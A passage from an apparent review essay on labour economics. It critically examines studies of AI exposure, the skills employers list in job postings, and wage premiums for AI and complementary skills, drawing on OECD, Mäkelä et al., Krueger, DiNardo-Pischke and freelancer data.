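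Changes in skill lists may not reflect changes in tasks, and this problem also affects the US study. Some of the skills that exposed American workplaces appeared to add may reflect better descriptions of the same work. Better descriptions are a weaker explanation for the skills they dropped, and the dropped skills are also the result that held up within firms.

Chen and colleagues used differences in leniency among patent examiners to show that AI caused the longer lists. A firm whose applications happen to go to lenient examiners gets more AI patents. This is better than a plain correlation, but a firm that is refused a patent still has the technology it developed. The method may therefore partly capture the benefits of owning a patent, such as higher profits or easier access to finance, which could also affect how a firm recruits.

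### Office skills in ten OECD countries

Green applied the US study's method to ten countries, including the United States, Germany and France, using the Felten index and job-posting data from the same company, now called Lightcast. Green excluded vacancies for AI specialists. Unlike the US study, Green's study reported whether demand for each type of skill rose or fell. The final years of data are 2021 and 2022, so nearly all the postings predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

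Demand for office skills rose by similar amounts in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, so AI was probably not the main cause. In the most exposed occupations, which include budget analysts and administrative assistants, the share of vacancies asking for at least one management skill rose from 67 to 72 percent, and demand for digital and cognitive skills rose by about 8 percentage points.

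Comparing workplaces gives the opposite result. The OECD reports that in workplaces with one standard deviation more exposure, the share of vacancies asking for management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by over 3 percentage points relative to similar workplaces. Green compares one standard deviation to the difference in exposure between a nail salon and a law office staffed mainly by secretaries and clerks. The OECD describes the change as small, since an average workplace posts about 20 vacancies and about one fewer would ask for any of these skills.

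The label "management" is misleading for some of the skills that declined, since the category includes budgeting, accounting, general office administration and basic project management. Among business skills, demand fell most for clerical work such as record-keeping. More surprisingly, demand for originality also fell. The estimates were fairly similar across countries, except that Austria had the largest fall and Canada had an increase.

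These are relative declines. Across all workplaces in Green's sample, the share of vacancies asking for management skills rose by 4.6 points, so a relative decline of nearly 4 points means that demand grew much more slowly in exposed workplaces, not necessarily that it fell. The findings suggest that AI was beginning to substitute for general office skills while other forces were still increasing demand for them.

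Green's results also show both displacement and productivity effects. Exposed workplaces posted fewer vacancies in highly exposed occupations and more in the least exposed ones. They asked slightly more often for physical and production skills, such as repair work and driving forklifts, though this varied between countries. *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada* (Green, 2024) also found more demand for social and language skills in exposed workplaces.

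Across the ten countries, total vacancies rose by an average of 3 percent with each standard deviation of exposure. The US estimate was negative, as in the earlier study, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Green used larger regions, later years and a sample that included the information sector, so this is not an exact replication. Still, the US result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the fall in hiring that Acemoglu and colleagues reported.

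Another difficulty with Green's study is that its comparison for the seven continental European countries runs from 2018–19 to 2021–22, across the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Exposed workplaces do more office work, much of which moved to people's homes, while less exposed ones do more work that has to happen on site. The study compares workplaces in the same industry and region, but an industry can contain both kinds of workplace. Some of the change in what European employers asked for may therefore reflect the pandemic.

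## Skills that employers ask for in AI roles and around them, 2018 to 2024

Unlike the exposure studies, which look at hiring in workplaces with many tasks that AI could do, Mäkelä and colleagues start from job postings that ask for AI skills. They examine which other skills those postings list, whether the jobs that list them pay more, and whether AI hiring coincides with changes in what employers want from workers in other roles. The June 2026 version of the study gives weaker support than the February 2025 version did for the claim in its subtitle, *How AI increases the demand for human skills*.

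The current version covers nearly 30 million postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand between 2018 and 2024. An AI role is a job whose posting asks for at least one specific AI skill. The study tests four hypotheses:

- H1a: AI roles ask for complementary skills more often than other jobs do.
- H1b: Within AI roles, complementary skills bring higher pay.
- H2a: Where AI roles are more common, non-AI roles ask more often for complementary skills.
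- H2b: Where AI roles are more common, non-AI roles ask less often for substitutable skills.

H1a holds for most of the complementary skills, but H1b holds for only one group of them. The results for H2a are in the same direction in every country, while there is clear support for H2b only in the United States.

H1a and H1b assume that people who build or run AI systems need other abilities to do it well. A model that nobody fully understands can produce biased results, for example, so an engineer who notices ethical problems is worth more to the employer. Mäkelä and colleagues express this as a positive cross-derivative between the two skills, meaning that the skills are complements in production.

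H2a and H2b concern people who do not work on AI. They may have to interpret the output of a colleague's model, or their employer may be trying to keep up with a competitor that uses AI. The study's example is self-driving cars, which could lead cities to hire more urban planners and fewer people to maintain traffic signals.

### Which jobs count as AI roles

The postings come from Lightcast, which attaches standard skill tags to the text of each advertisement. *Supporting Information for Complement or Substitute?*, the study's appendix, classifies a posting as an AI role if it has at least one tag from Lightcast's group of AI and machine learning skills. The tags "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not count, because companies often use these words to describe themselves. A posting for a human resources manager at an AI company therefore counts as a non-AI role unless it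 asks for a more specific AI skill.

This rule avoids many false matches, but it identifies few jobs. In the February 2025 version, with a somewhat different list of 115 AI skills, only 47,871 of 11.7 million US postings (0.4 percent) counted as AI roles. Someone who drafts reports with a chatbot every day counts as being in a non-AI role if the job advertisement did not mention that task. The comparison group must have included many such people in the last two years of the data. If AI had already changed their work in the same way as AI roles, the gap between the two groups would understate AI's effect.

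AI roles also include very different kinds of work. The February 2025 version divided AI skills into "creator" skills, such as large language modelling, and "user" skills, such as ChatGPT, which appeared mostly in postings for writers and editors. At first, postings for AI users asked for complementary skills less often than postings for creators did, but by 2022 they asked for them just as often. Mäkelä and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was spreading into everyday work.

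The classification makes that hard to judge because many of the "users" were probably engineers. It counted PyTorch, a software library engineers use to build neural networks, as a user skill, but its predecessor Torch as a creator skill. The June 2026 version distinguishes AI-creator occupations from AI-user occupations, which comes closer to separating people who build AI from those who apply it in other work. The appendix also gives separate results on demand for management, business and finance, sales, and office support.

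Online postings over-represent professional work. Computer and mathematical jobs made up 9.2 percent of the US postings in the February 2025 version but only 3.3 percent of US employment. Food preparation and serving jobs made up 4.8 percent of postings and 8.6 percent of employment. This matters little when comparing office jobs, but it means the results provide hardly any evidence about manual work.

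### How a skill gets its label

Mäkelä and colleagues took the labels from earlier research, so they only had to find tags that matched the seven complementary and four substitutable clusters. The examples below come from the February 2025 version, which lists more tags for some clusters.

| Cluster | Label | Examples of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | Complementary | Critical thinking, problem solving |
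| Digital literacy | Complementary | Computer literacy, basic internet skills |
| Resilience | Complementary | Adaptability, stress management |
| Technical proficiency | Complementary | Technical acumen, information technology |
| Ethics | Complementary | Business ethics, ethical standards |
| Working with others | Complementary | Teamwork, communication |
| Self-efficiency | Complementary | Self-motivation, strong work ethic |
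| Summary and reporting | Substitutable | Report writing, memos |
| Language and text review | Substitutable | Editing, grammar, multilingualism |
| Customer service | Substitutable | Customer service |
| Office and financial administration | Substitutable | Spreadsheets, budgeting |

For the later version, the researchers used a language model to compare each cluster's name with every tag that appeared in more than 1,000 postings. They then chose the relevant tags by hand from the ten closest in meaning to each name. An employer is counted as asking for a cluster if its posting has at least one of that cluster's tags.

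A posting needs only one of a cluster's tags to count, so the most common tag can determine the cluster's result. Nearly all the postings that ask for "digital literacy" in the 2026 version ask for computer literacy. Employers wanted that from office staff long before they used AI, and it is hardly what most people mean when they recommend digital skills for an age of AI.

"Language and text review" has a similar problem, because most of its postings are tagged "English language" or "multilingualism". A hotel that wants a Spanish-speaking receptionist counts as asking for a skill that AI can replace, even if the receptionist never edits or translates a document. If the hotel stops asking for Spanish, the data will show a fall in demand for text review.

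### From postings to estimates

To test H1a, Mäkelä and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability p that a posting asks for a given cluster depends on whether the job is an AI role:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × (AI role) + controls

The ratio p/(1 − p) is called the odds. If employers ask for a skill in 70 percent of postings, the odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.3. A positive β₁ means the odds are higher in AI roles. The controls are other features of the job that could affect what an employer asks for. In the February 2025 version, they included the education and experience required, the year, and whether the job was full-time.

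The February 2025 version found a β₁ of 0.195 for complementary skills as a whole and described it as a 22 percent higher likelihood, but the coefficient corresponds to a 22 percent increase in the odds, not in the probability. Close to 70 percent of non-AI postings already asked for at least one complementary skill, so 22 percent higher odds would raise the share to only 74 percent.

The test of H1b was whether AI roles that listed a particular cluster paid more than those that didn't, among postings that included a salary. The 2026 estimates use 9,990 postings. Because the outcome is the logarithm of pay, a coefficient of 0.05 means about 5 percent higher pay.

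This does not quite test whether AI makes the skill more valuable, because adaptable people might earn 5 percent more in every kind of job. A test would need to compare the premium in AI roles with the premium for the same skill in similar jobs without AI. The February 2025 version made this comparison for data scientists, and reported that resilience brought them a larger premium than it brought people in other AI roles or in non-AI roles.

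To test H2a and H2b, Mäkelä and colleagues grouped the postings by year and by company, industry or region. They then estimated how the share of non-AI postings that ask for complementary or substitutable skills varies with AI roles' share of all postings. The main estimates include only companies, industries and regions with at least one AI role. They used a version of logistic regression for shares, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent.

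### What AI roles ask for

Five of the seven complementary skill clusters, including analytical thinking, resilience and digital literacy, are more common in AI roles than in other jobs. Mäkelä and colleagues also estimated these differences separately for managers, business and finance staff, sales staff and office support staff. Both the skills employers asked for in AI roles and the size of the differences varied across these groups.

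The gap also depends on how senior the job is. Among jobs that require little experience, employers ask for most of the complementary skill clusters more often in AI roles than in non-AI roles. Among senior jobs, the difference largely disappears because employers ask for these skills more often in all roles. Junior AI roles may resemble senior jobs in other fields, with more independent work and more contact with other departments. If so, these features of the work, rather than AI itself, would explain part of the gap.

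The results for data scientists in the February 2025 version show how much the clusters can differ within one occupation.

| Cluster | Difference in the odds that a data scientist posting asks for it |
|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | +89% |
| Technical proficiency | +41% |
| Resilience | +36% |
| Digital literacy | +18% |
| Self-efficiency | +13% |
| Working with others | +7% |
| Ethics | −44% |

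The ethics result fits poorly with the argument that opaque models create a need for ethical judgment. But employers may want that judgment without mentioning it in the job advertisement, or may assign it to a lawyer or compliance officer. Mäkelä and colleagues found that demand for ethics skills in AI roles had grown, but from a low level.

Substitutable skills show no consistent pattern in AI roles. Employers asked for customer service less often in AI roles than in non-AI roles throughout the period. They also asked for language review and office administration less often in AI roles until 2023, then more often. Summary and reporting was more common in AI roles in every year, although large language models are particularly good at summarising. Workers in these roles may still have to write up results, or employers may want people who can check whether a model's summary is correct.

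### One premium among seven clusters

The median advertised salary is highest in AI roles that ask for complementary skills and lowest in non-AI roles. That ranking seems to support H1b, but it reflects differences in education, experience and occupation as well as the value of the skills.

Once the regression accounts for such differences, only resilience has a clear wage premium, of about 5 percent. Several of the other complementary clusters have negative coefficients: AI roles for which employers ask for these skills pay less than otherwise similar AI roles. In the abstract of the June 2026 version, Mäkelä and colleagues nevertheless report "meaningful wage premiums" for complementary skills, particularly in managerial, sales and finance roles that work with AI. For AI roles as a whole, the estimates support that description only for resilience.

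A negative coefficient may reflect what employers choose to mention in advertisements, so it does not show that learning to work with others lowers pay. Employers may take teamwork and computer literacy for granted in their best-paid jobs and mention them mainly when advertising junior ones. When advertising for highly paid engineers, they may list technical requirements instead. Controlling for experience and education reduces this problem, but two jobs that require a master's degree and three years' experience can still be very different.

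Scarcity is another possible explanation. Millions of people are computer literate, and almost anyone can claim to be a team player, so employers can find these abilities without paying extra, even if AI makes them more useful. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, a skill commands a premium only if few people have it. But adaptability may be no rarer than teamwork, so scarcity does not obviously explain why resilience was the exception.

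The pay premium for resilience could also reflect which employers ask for it. In the February 2025 version, the tags for resilience include "growth mindedness" and "learning agility", which a well-funded technology company is more likely to use than a county hospital. If such companies pay more for every job, postings with these tags will show higher pay even if employers don't pay extra for resilience. The February version partly allowed for this by controlling for whether the employer was one of the 500 largest US companies, but many well-paying technology firms are smaller than that.

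All these figures are advertised salaries, which can differ from what the new employee earns. Mäkelä and colleagues argue that advertised salaries still show what employers are willing to pay when recruiting.

### Demand in jobs without AI

In the United States, companies with a larger share of AI roles ask for complementary skills more often in their other jobs, and for substitutable skills less often. If AI roles make up 10 percentage points more of one company's postings than of another's, the share of its non-AI postings that list complementary skills is about 0.75 points higher (a slope of 0.075), and the share that list substitutable skills is about 0.9 points lower (a slope of −0.09).

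These differences are small given the large change in hiring. Among 1,000 non-AI vacancies at a company, between seven and eight more would ask for a complementary skill, and nine fewer would ask for a substitutable one.

The rise in complementary skills also appears in the other countries, across companies, industries and regions. In most of these comparisons, the relationship was stronger in 2023 and 2024 than in 2018 and 2019, the exception being UK industries. The fall in substitutable skills is much less clear outside the United States. In the United Kingdom, the appendix's plots show only a slight negative relationship, and only among companies. In Australia and New Zealand, the fall does not appear, and employers asked for substitutable skills in non-AI roles more often in the later years than in the earlier ones.

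The abstract of the 2026 version presents both changes as trends that hold across countries, which is too strong for H2b. The difference between countries also matters for the theory, because displacement should lower demand for substitutable skills wherever firms use AI for the same tasks. American companies may have been further ahead in using AI, or something particular to the United States may have lowered demand for customer service and office work in companies that also hired AI specialists.

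### What changed after February 2025

The February 2025 version used US postings up to 2023, with smaller tests for the UK and Australia. The claims in its abstract were stronger than those in the current abstract.

| | February 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary skills in AI roles | AI roles "nearly twice as likely" to ask for skills such as resilience | More demand for five of seven clusters |
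| Substitutable skills in AI roles | 35 percent lower odds | No longer a hypothesis; summary and reporting is more common in AI roles |
| Pay for complementary skills | 5 to 10 percent more for data scientists with resilience or ethics skills | About 5 percent for resilience only; several clusters negative |
| Non-AI roles | Complementary effects up to 1.7 times larger than substitution effects | US company slopes of 0.075 and −0.09 |

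The phrase "nearly twice as likely" applied only to particular skills in particular jobs. Resilience, for instance, was 92 percent more common in roles that used machine learning than in non-AI roles. For complementary skills as a whole, the estimate in the same version was the 22 percent increase in odds described above.

The claims about pay were inconsistent even within that version. Its abstract gave a range of 5 to 10 percent for data scientists, while the results gave 4 percent for resilience and 8 percent for ethics. Across all AI roles, postings that asked for complementary skills paid 4.1 percent less after controls, and the conclusion reported no evidence of a general premium. The 2026 version's results for each cluster confirm that most complementary skills do not bring higher pay, although the abstracts of both versions suggest that they do.

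The 2025 results seemed to support the hypothesis about substitutable skills in AI roles. Employers asked for summary and reporting skills 78 percent less often in roles involving language technology than in non-AI roles. In the later version, employers ask for these skills more often in AI roles than in non-AI roles in every year. The lists of AI skills and reporting skills both changed between the versions, so the reversed result is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

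The figure of 1.7 came from a calculation of jobs. Mäkelä and colleagues estimated that the growth of AI hiring had added 243,477 complementary non-AI roles a year in the United States and removed 145,637 substitutable ones. Together with new AI roles, this gave a net gain of 287,593 jobs a year. The calculation has several weaknesses:

- About four fifths of the added roles were in computer and mathematical occupations, where, as they noted themselves, it is hard to separate AI roles from the jobs around them. Outside those occupations, the ratio was about 1.5.
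- One posting can ask for both kinds of skill and so count on both sides. Subtracting one number from the other does not give a number of jobs.
- More postings asked for complementary skills to begin with, so the same percentage change produces a larger number. The estimated percentage effects for occupations were much closer, at 0.028 and −0.024 percent for each 1 percent increase in AI postings, and the second was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

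That version also reported that a doubling of AI postings in an industry was associated with 5.4 percent more complementary non-AI postings. Mäkelä and colleagues got this figure by taking their estimate of 0.054 percent more for each 1 percent rise in AI postings and multiplying it by a hundred. Because percentages compound, their model implies about 3.8 percent more for a doubling.

The 2026 version measures shares of postings instead of numbers, and companies instead of occupations, so its slopes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they don't support the claim that complementary effects are larger. In American companies, substitutable skills decline slightly more steeply than complementary ones rise.

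### A test that cannot change the labels

The design can show whether employers ask more often for the skills that earlier researchers called complementary, but not whether those researchers were right about any of them. If demand for analytical thinking rises alongside AI, the study counts this as complementarity. If demand for summary and reporting rises too, the study still classifies that skill as substitutable.

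The choice of clusters makes this problem more serious. Earlier research also regarded basic data skills, information management, and prediction and forecasting as substitutable, but Mäkelä and colleagues left all three out of the 2026 version because they expected these skills to appear in the same postings as AI skills. They explain that data scientists use AI to make forecasts, and that AI researchers need colleagues who manage the company's information.

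Both points are reasonable grounds for doubting that these skills are substitutable, so they should be reported as results. The February 2025 version found that information management, prediction and decision-making were more common in every category of AI role than in non-AI roles. Leaving out skills because they go together with AI makes the remaining substitutable group more likely to behave as predicted. Omitting basic data skills had the opposite effect, since that version found them much less common in AI roles. The net effect of the selection on the results is unclear, but the groups no longer fully represent the earlier predictions.

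The labels may also be out of date. Much of the research behind them is from before large language models, when it was safe to assume that people would still do the analytical thinking. The February 2025 version cites experiments in which AI solved problems and produced ideas, work previously done by highly educated staff. A fixed label cannot show that a skill which complemented AI in 2018 had become substitutable by 2024.

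A more informative approach would be to estimate each tag's relationship with AI hiring separately, without sorting the tags first, and then check whether the same tags rise and fall in later years or in other countries. The data are large enough for this. The results would show, for example, whether the pattern for "computer literacy" is closer to that for "adaptability" or "spreadsheets".

### Long advertisements

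A job posting that lists many skills is more likely to include at least one from any given group. Suppose each listed skill has a 5 percent chance of being complementary, in every kind of job. A posting that lists 10 skills then has a 40 percent chance of including at least one complementary skill, and a posting that lists 20 has a 64 percent chance. If postings for AI roles list more skills, those roles will appear to require complementary skills more often, even though employers have the same preferences across jobs.

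In a robustness check in the 2026 version, Mäkelä and colleagues controlled for the number of skills per posting, and the coefficient for complementary skills turned negative. The positive result therefore depends on leaving out that control.

However, this control can overcorrect in comparisons between AI roles and other jobs. An AI role has at least one AI tag by definition, and often several. If two postings have 15 tags each and four of the tags on one are AI skills, only its other 11 tags can be complementary skills. At the same 5 percent chance per tag, that posting has a 43 percent chance of containing a complementary skill, compared with 54 percent for the other. Counting only non-AI tags would make the comparison fairer.

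The February 2025 version has some evidence for H1a that is not affected by the problem of length. Complementary skills made up 17.8 percent of the tags in AI roles and 14.2 percent in non-AI roles. After controls, the difference shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9. AI roles may therefore put a little more emphasis on these skills, but the broad list of tags used in that version included very common ones such as "communication" and "management".

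Another reason for caution is that, with millions of postings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Mäkelä and colleagues tested this for the February 2025 version by repeating the regression on 1,000 random samples of 10,000 postings. The coefficient for complementary skills averaged 0.217, close to the main estimate, but ranged from about −1.0 to 1.5. Most of that spread is unsurprising, since each sample contains only about 40 AI roles, but it does show that the full dataset is needed to see the result reliably.

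### Companies that hire for AI are different

Skills that appear in the same posting need not be complements in production, and this caveat applies directly to H1a. Most AI roles involve analysis, so employers would ask for analytical thinking even if AI tools did not make it more valuable. The separate estimates for managers or sales staff are more useful than the overall comparison because they compare people in broadly similar work. Even so, a sales manager who needs an AI skill probably works for a different kind of company from one who does not.

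The same difficulty applies to H2a and H2b at the level of whole companies. A retailer might advertise 100 non-AI jobs, 20 for analysts and 80 for cashiers. If 60 percent of analyst postings and 30 percent of cashier postings list complementary skills, the overall share is 36 percent. A few years later, the retailer has moved much of its business online. It hires AI specialists to recommend products, and its 100 non-AI jobs are now for 60 analysts and 40 cashiers. The overall share rises to 48 percent, although the percentages for analysts and cashiers are the same as before. The move online caused both the AI hiring and the new mix of jobs.

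Controls help only as far as they capture such changes. Mäkelä and colleagues accept that their results do not establish causality, and call for experiments or studies that follow changes over time. Comparing the same job title in the same company before and after the company begins to hire for AI would remove the problem in the retailer example.

The regional estimates suggest that differences of this kind are large. In US regions where the share of AI roles is one percentage point higher, the share of non-AI postings asking for complementary skills is 4.46 points higher. The figure is 1.25 points in the United Kingdom and 18.23 points in Australia and New Zealand. The US regional slope is about 60 times the slope for companies.

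Part of the gap comes from scale, because AI roles are such a small share of all postings that adding one percentage point would more than triple that share in a typical region. But it is hard to believe that one more AI vacancy in every hundred would lead Australian employers to change their requirements in 18 others. Cities that attract AI companies also have more universities, head offices and consultancies, which ask for analytical thinking and teamwork regardless of local AI hiring. Mäkelä and colleagues concluded that the unusual result for Australia and New Zealand was unlikely to come from a few outlying regions. That makes an error in the data less likely, but it does not show how else the regions and years with more AI hiring differ from the rest.

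## Pay for AI skills and for combinations of skills

Job postings that ask for AI skills advertise higher pay than similar postings that do not, and career advice often treats the difference as what a worker would gain by learning those skills. Economists debated in the 1990s whether the higher pay of workers who used computers could be read the same way. "The Returns to Computer Use Revisited: Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?" (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) found that German workers who used pencils at work also earned more, by nearly as much as computer users did. This suggests that the pay difference for computer use came at least partly from other differences between the workers or their jobs, and the same could be true of AI skills.

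### Computers and pencils

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used US household surveys from 1984 and 1989 that asked people whether they used a computer directly at work. He estimated

ln(wage) = α + β × (uses a computer) + controls

β is the skill premium in log points. The estimate depends heavily on which controls the regression includes, as Krueger's results for 1989 show.

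| Controls | Extra pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal characteristics | 21% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 18% |
| The same, with 44 narrower occupations instead | 14% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 11% |

The premium for computer use shrank with each set of controls, and it might have shrunk further if the survey had recorded more about people and their jobs. Krueger therefore looked for other evidence that employers were paying for computer skills. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18 percent more than those who used none, while those who used one only at home earned 7 percent more. If computer use were only a sign of ability, the two groups should have earned the same premium. Among people whose education had ended with high school, the premium for computer use was about 11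 percent and hardly changed after controlling for test scores, grades and parents' education.

Krueger also compared people in the same job and found that secretaries who used computers earned about 9 percent more than other secretaries in 1989. In his telephone survey of temporary employment agencies, 98 percent of those that answered the question said that employers would pay more for a secretary with computer skills. The agencies put typical pay at $12.77 an hour with these skills and $9.14 without. Most agencies also trained secretaries at their own expense, even though the secretaries were free to leave afterwards, which suggests that clients valued the training.

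However, Krueger himself found that e-mail was the computer use associated with the highest pay. He thought this was probably because senior executives used it.

In 1997 the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke published a similar analysis of German surveys, which had asked about many tools besides computers. In the early 1990s German computer users earned about 17 percent more than similar workers, close to the American figure. But people who used a pen or pencil at work earned about 13 percent more, and those who used a calculator or a telephone or sat down while working also earned large premiums. Employers do not pay extra for the ability to use a pencil, but people who write or sit at work mostly have office jobs, which pay better for reasons that the controls do not fully capture.

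The pencil result shows that this kind of regression can produce a premium of over 10 percent for a skill that nearly everyone has. It does not prove that computer skills were worthless. Krueger's comparison among secretaries, for instance, cannot reflect a difference between office and factory work. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, argues that Krueger's estimate is implausibly large. If it measured a return to training, the average computer user would have needed the equivalent of two years of schooling to learn to use the machine. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2007) reports that research on computer use and pay practically stopped after the German study.

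### What a premium for a combination would look like

Even a perfectly measured premium for one skill would not show that the skill complements another. For that, the regression needs an interaction term, which measures whether skill A pays more when the worker also has skill B:

ln(wage) = α + β_A × A + β_B × B + γ × (A × B) + controls

Suppose workers with neither skill earn $20 an hour, those with only A earn $22, and those with only B earn $24. The separate premiums are 10 and 20 percent, so with no interaction, workers with both skills would earn 20 × 1.1 × 1.2 = $26.40. If they actually earn $30, that is about 14 percent more than the separate premiums imply, and γ is about 0.13.

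Because the regression uses logarithms, γ measures complementarity in percentages, not dollars. Even when γ is zero, skill A adds $2 to the hourly pay of someone without skill B and $2.40 to the pay of someone with it, so the skills are already weak complements in the sense of having a positive cross-derivative.

B can also be a technology rather than a second skill. Mäkelä and colleagues' estimate of the resilience premium doesn't include this comparison, but Krueger's data allow it for computers and schooling. In 1989 the pay premium for using a computer at work was about 17 percent for someone with 12 years of schooling and 24 percent for someone with 16. This difference is consistent with the task model, in which computers complement the work that graduates tend to do, but it could also arise if firms gave computers first to the graduates with the best jobs.

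The best-known evidence on a combination of skills comes from the economist David Deming, who in 2017 compared two groups of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. The surveys followed the same people for years and recorded their actual earnings. Deming measured cognitive skill with a test that the respondents took when young, and social skill with questions such as how outgoing they were. In his model, members of a team trade tasks so that each can do what they are best at. Social skills make this trading easier, which helps people most when they have something valuable to specialise in. The model therefore predicts that social skills raise pay more for people with high cognitive skill, and Deming found this in the older group.

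The return to social skills rose considerably between the two groups. Employment and pay also grew strongly in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills, while the share of US employment in jobs that required mathematics but little social interaction fell by 3.3 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The rising return to social skills is a change in one β and does not by itself show that γ rose too. Selection is also possible, since outgoing people may negotiate pay more confidently or have better-connected friends. But the surveys measured these skills in youth, before most of the respondents' careers, so high salaries are unlikely to have produced the high scores.

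Two skills can also raise pay by less together than the sum of their separate premiums. In China, jobs that call for both programming and data engineering pay about 33 percent more than jobs that call for neither, though the separate premiums add up to about 56 percent. AI skills and programming overlap in the same way, but less strongly. Employers who want a technically able person may list several skills that such people usually have and pay for the ability only once.

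### Advertised pay for AI skills

Most estimates of the pay premium for AI skills use salaries in job postings, so they measure the pay employers offer. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva and colleagues, 2021) covers US postings from 2010 to 2019. Employers offered 11 percent more in postings that listed AI skills than in other postings by the same firm, and 5 percent more than in other postings with the same job title.

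The comparison within firms matters because the firms that hired most for AI were richer and also offered higher pay in jobs unrelated to AI. A regression that doesn't control for the employer would count some of that higher pay as a return to AI skills.

Comparing jobs with the same title removes differences between, say, software engineers and office managers, but it may also remove part of the skill's value. If learning machine learning allows a programmer to become a data scientist, the raise that comes with the new title is part of what the skill is worth. Krueger had the same reservation about controlling for occupation. Neither comparison accounts for differences in the workers employers expected to hire. A firm that asks for machine learning may expect to hire a better mathematician than a firm that does not, and would have to pay that person more whatever they worked on. Alekseeva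 and colleagues found the highest premium among managers, which is similar to Krueger's finding about executives and e-mail.

The premium also depends on whether the job involves building AI or using it. Among US job postings from the same firm, occupation and county with the same number of skills, those that list newly emerging skills in developing AI tools offer about 9 percent higher pay. The premium for new skills in using AI tools is about 4 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to most workers, because far more people will use AI at work than will build it.

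UK estimates are higher. Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2024), in *Skills or Degree?*, analysed about 11 million UK postings from January 2018 to June 2024 and found a premium of 23 percent for AI skills. Among degrees, only a doctorate brought a higher premium, at 33 percent. Between 2018 and 2023, AI roles grew by 21 percent as a share of all postings, while mentions of university requirements in those roles fell by 15 percent. Bone and colleagues conclude that employers short of people with AI skills began to hire for the skills themselves and cared less about degrees.

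Scarcity could plausibly explain both changes, but the postings do not show who got the jobs. An employer may leave the degree out of an advertisement for a machine learning engineer because nearly every serious applicant has one. AI roles may also have spread from research laboratories into more ordinary jobs that never required a degree, which would lower the average degree requirement even if no employer had changed its policy.

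Ranking the two premiums misleads someone choosing between a degree and a short AI course. Many people who can do the jobs with the 23 percent premium learned the necessary mathematics and programming at university. A degree also helps people get into well-paid occupations, but a regression that compares jobs within the same occupation leaves out that benefit.

The 23 percent figure comes from job postings, which describe vacancies rather than candidates. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the higher advertised salary that candidates with AI skills command. Adding an AI course to her CV does not qualify an office manager for the vacancies that pay 23 percent more.

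### The price of 962 skills

Freelance platforms record the rates clients pay and the skills each project uses, so their data come closer to measuring the pay workers receive. Stephany and Teutloff used 49,884 projects that 25,170 US freelancers completed between 2014 and 2022. They ran a separate regression for each of 962 skills, with the logarithm of the project's hourly rate as the outcome, and controlled for the year, the freelancer's number of past projects and the project's category, out of 12 broad ones.

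The average premium was 8 percent across all skills and 21 percent across the AI skills.

| Skill | Premium |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 40% |
| TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks | 38% |
| Deep learning | 27% |
| Natural language processing | 19% |
| Data science | 17% |
| Data analysis | 14% |
| Python | 8% |
| C++ | 7% |
| Java | 5% |

With only 12 categories, the regression may compare a client who needs a neural network with one who needs a small website repaired. The number of past projects is also a crude measure of ability, since a newcomer to the platform may have a doctorate and ten years in industry. Stephany and Teutloff warn against concluding that someone who learns deep learning will earn 27 percent more, and regard the premiums as a guide to which skills are worth more.

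Their main interest was in why some skills have higher premiums. They drew a network in which a link joins two skills if freelancers use both in the same project, and the link is stronger the more often this happens. For each skill they then calculated three measures of complementarity:

- the number of other skills it is linked to
- how evenly its use is spread across those skills
- the average premium of the three skills most closely linked to it

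If two skills often appear in the same projects, a few very well-paid projects could raise both premiums. The third measure therefore uses neighbours' premiums calculated only from projects that did not use the skill in question.

The neighbours' premium was a strong predictor. Where it was 10 percentage points higher, the skill's own premium was about 7.6 points higher. Supply, demand and the field a skill belonged to explained about 10 percent of the variation in premiums, and adding the three measures of complementarity raised this to 46 percent.

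That is good evidence that valuable skills cluster together, but clustering can arise without complementarity. Contract law and corporate tax may both pay well because companies with large budgets buy them. Each would then have a valuable neighbour, even if a lawyer who knew both earned no more than the sum of the two separate premiums. Excluding shared projects does not solve this, because the same kind of client also pays for the remaining projects. The regression has no γ for any pair of skills.

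A second calculation by Stephany and Teutloff comes closer to measuring an interaction between skills. They assigned each freelancer to the field that supplied most of their skills, then estimated the premium for each skill separately by field. Skills were generally worth more to freelancers from outside the skill's own field. The premium for software skills was seven times as large for marketing freelancers as for software freelancers, and ten times as large for finance and legal freelancers.

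Part of this pattern may come from the comparison group. Nearly every project by a software freelancer uses some software skill, so the premium for Python is measured against skills such as Java. Most marketing projects use no programming, so the premium there compares Python with no programming. Marketing projects that need Python may also be larger or more analytical than the rest. The result still supports the modest conclusion that a second skill from another field tends to go with higher pay than one more skill from the same field, but the multiples depend too much on the method to be taken literally.

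Supply and demand also mattered. Between 2015–18 and 2019–22, demand for deep learning and TensorFlow grew faster than the number of freelancers who offered them, and their premiums rose, while the premium for Java fell. One percent more workers with a skill lowers its value by about 0.27 percentage points. Stephany and Teutloff give the figure as 27 percentage points, and Bone and colleagues repeat it, but the regression uses the logarithm of the number of workers, so the coefficient of −0.27 has to be divided by 100 to give the effect of a one percent increase.

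### Putting AI skills on a CV at random

In experiments, researchers can separate the effect of AI skills from differences in ability by randomly choosing which CVs mention AI, so that applicants with and without AI skills are equally able on average. So far, these experiments have measured employers' choices rather than pay.

For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to real vacancies in the United Kingdom and added advanced AI qualifications to a random selection of the applications. They ran the experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT, and chose entry-level jobs that did not ask for these qualifications. Overall, the qualifications had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a callback. They helped in engineering and marketing, but when researchers test several fields separately, one or two may show an effect by chance.

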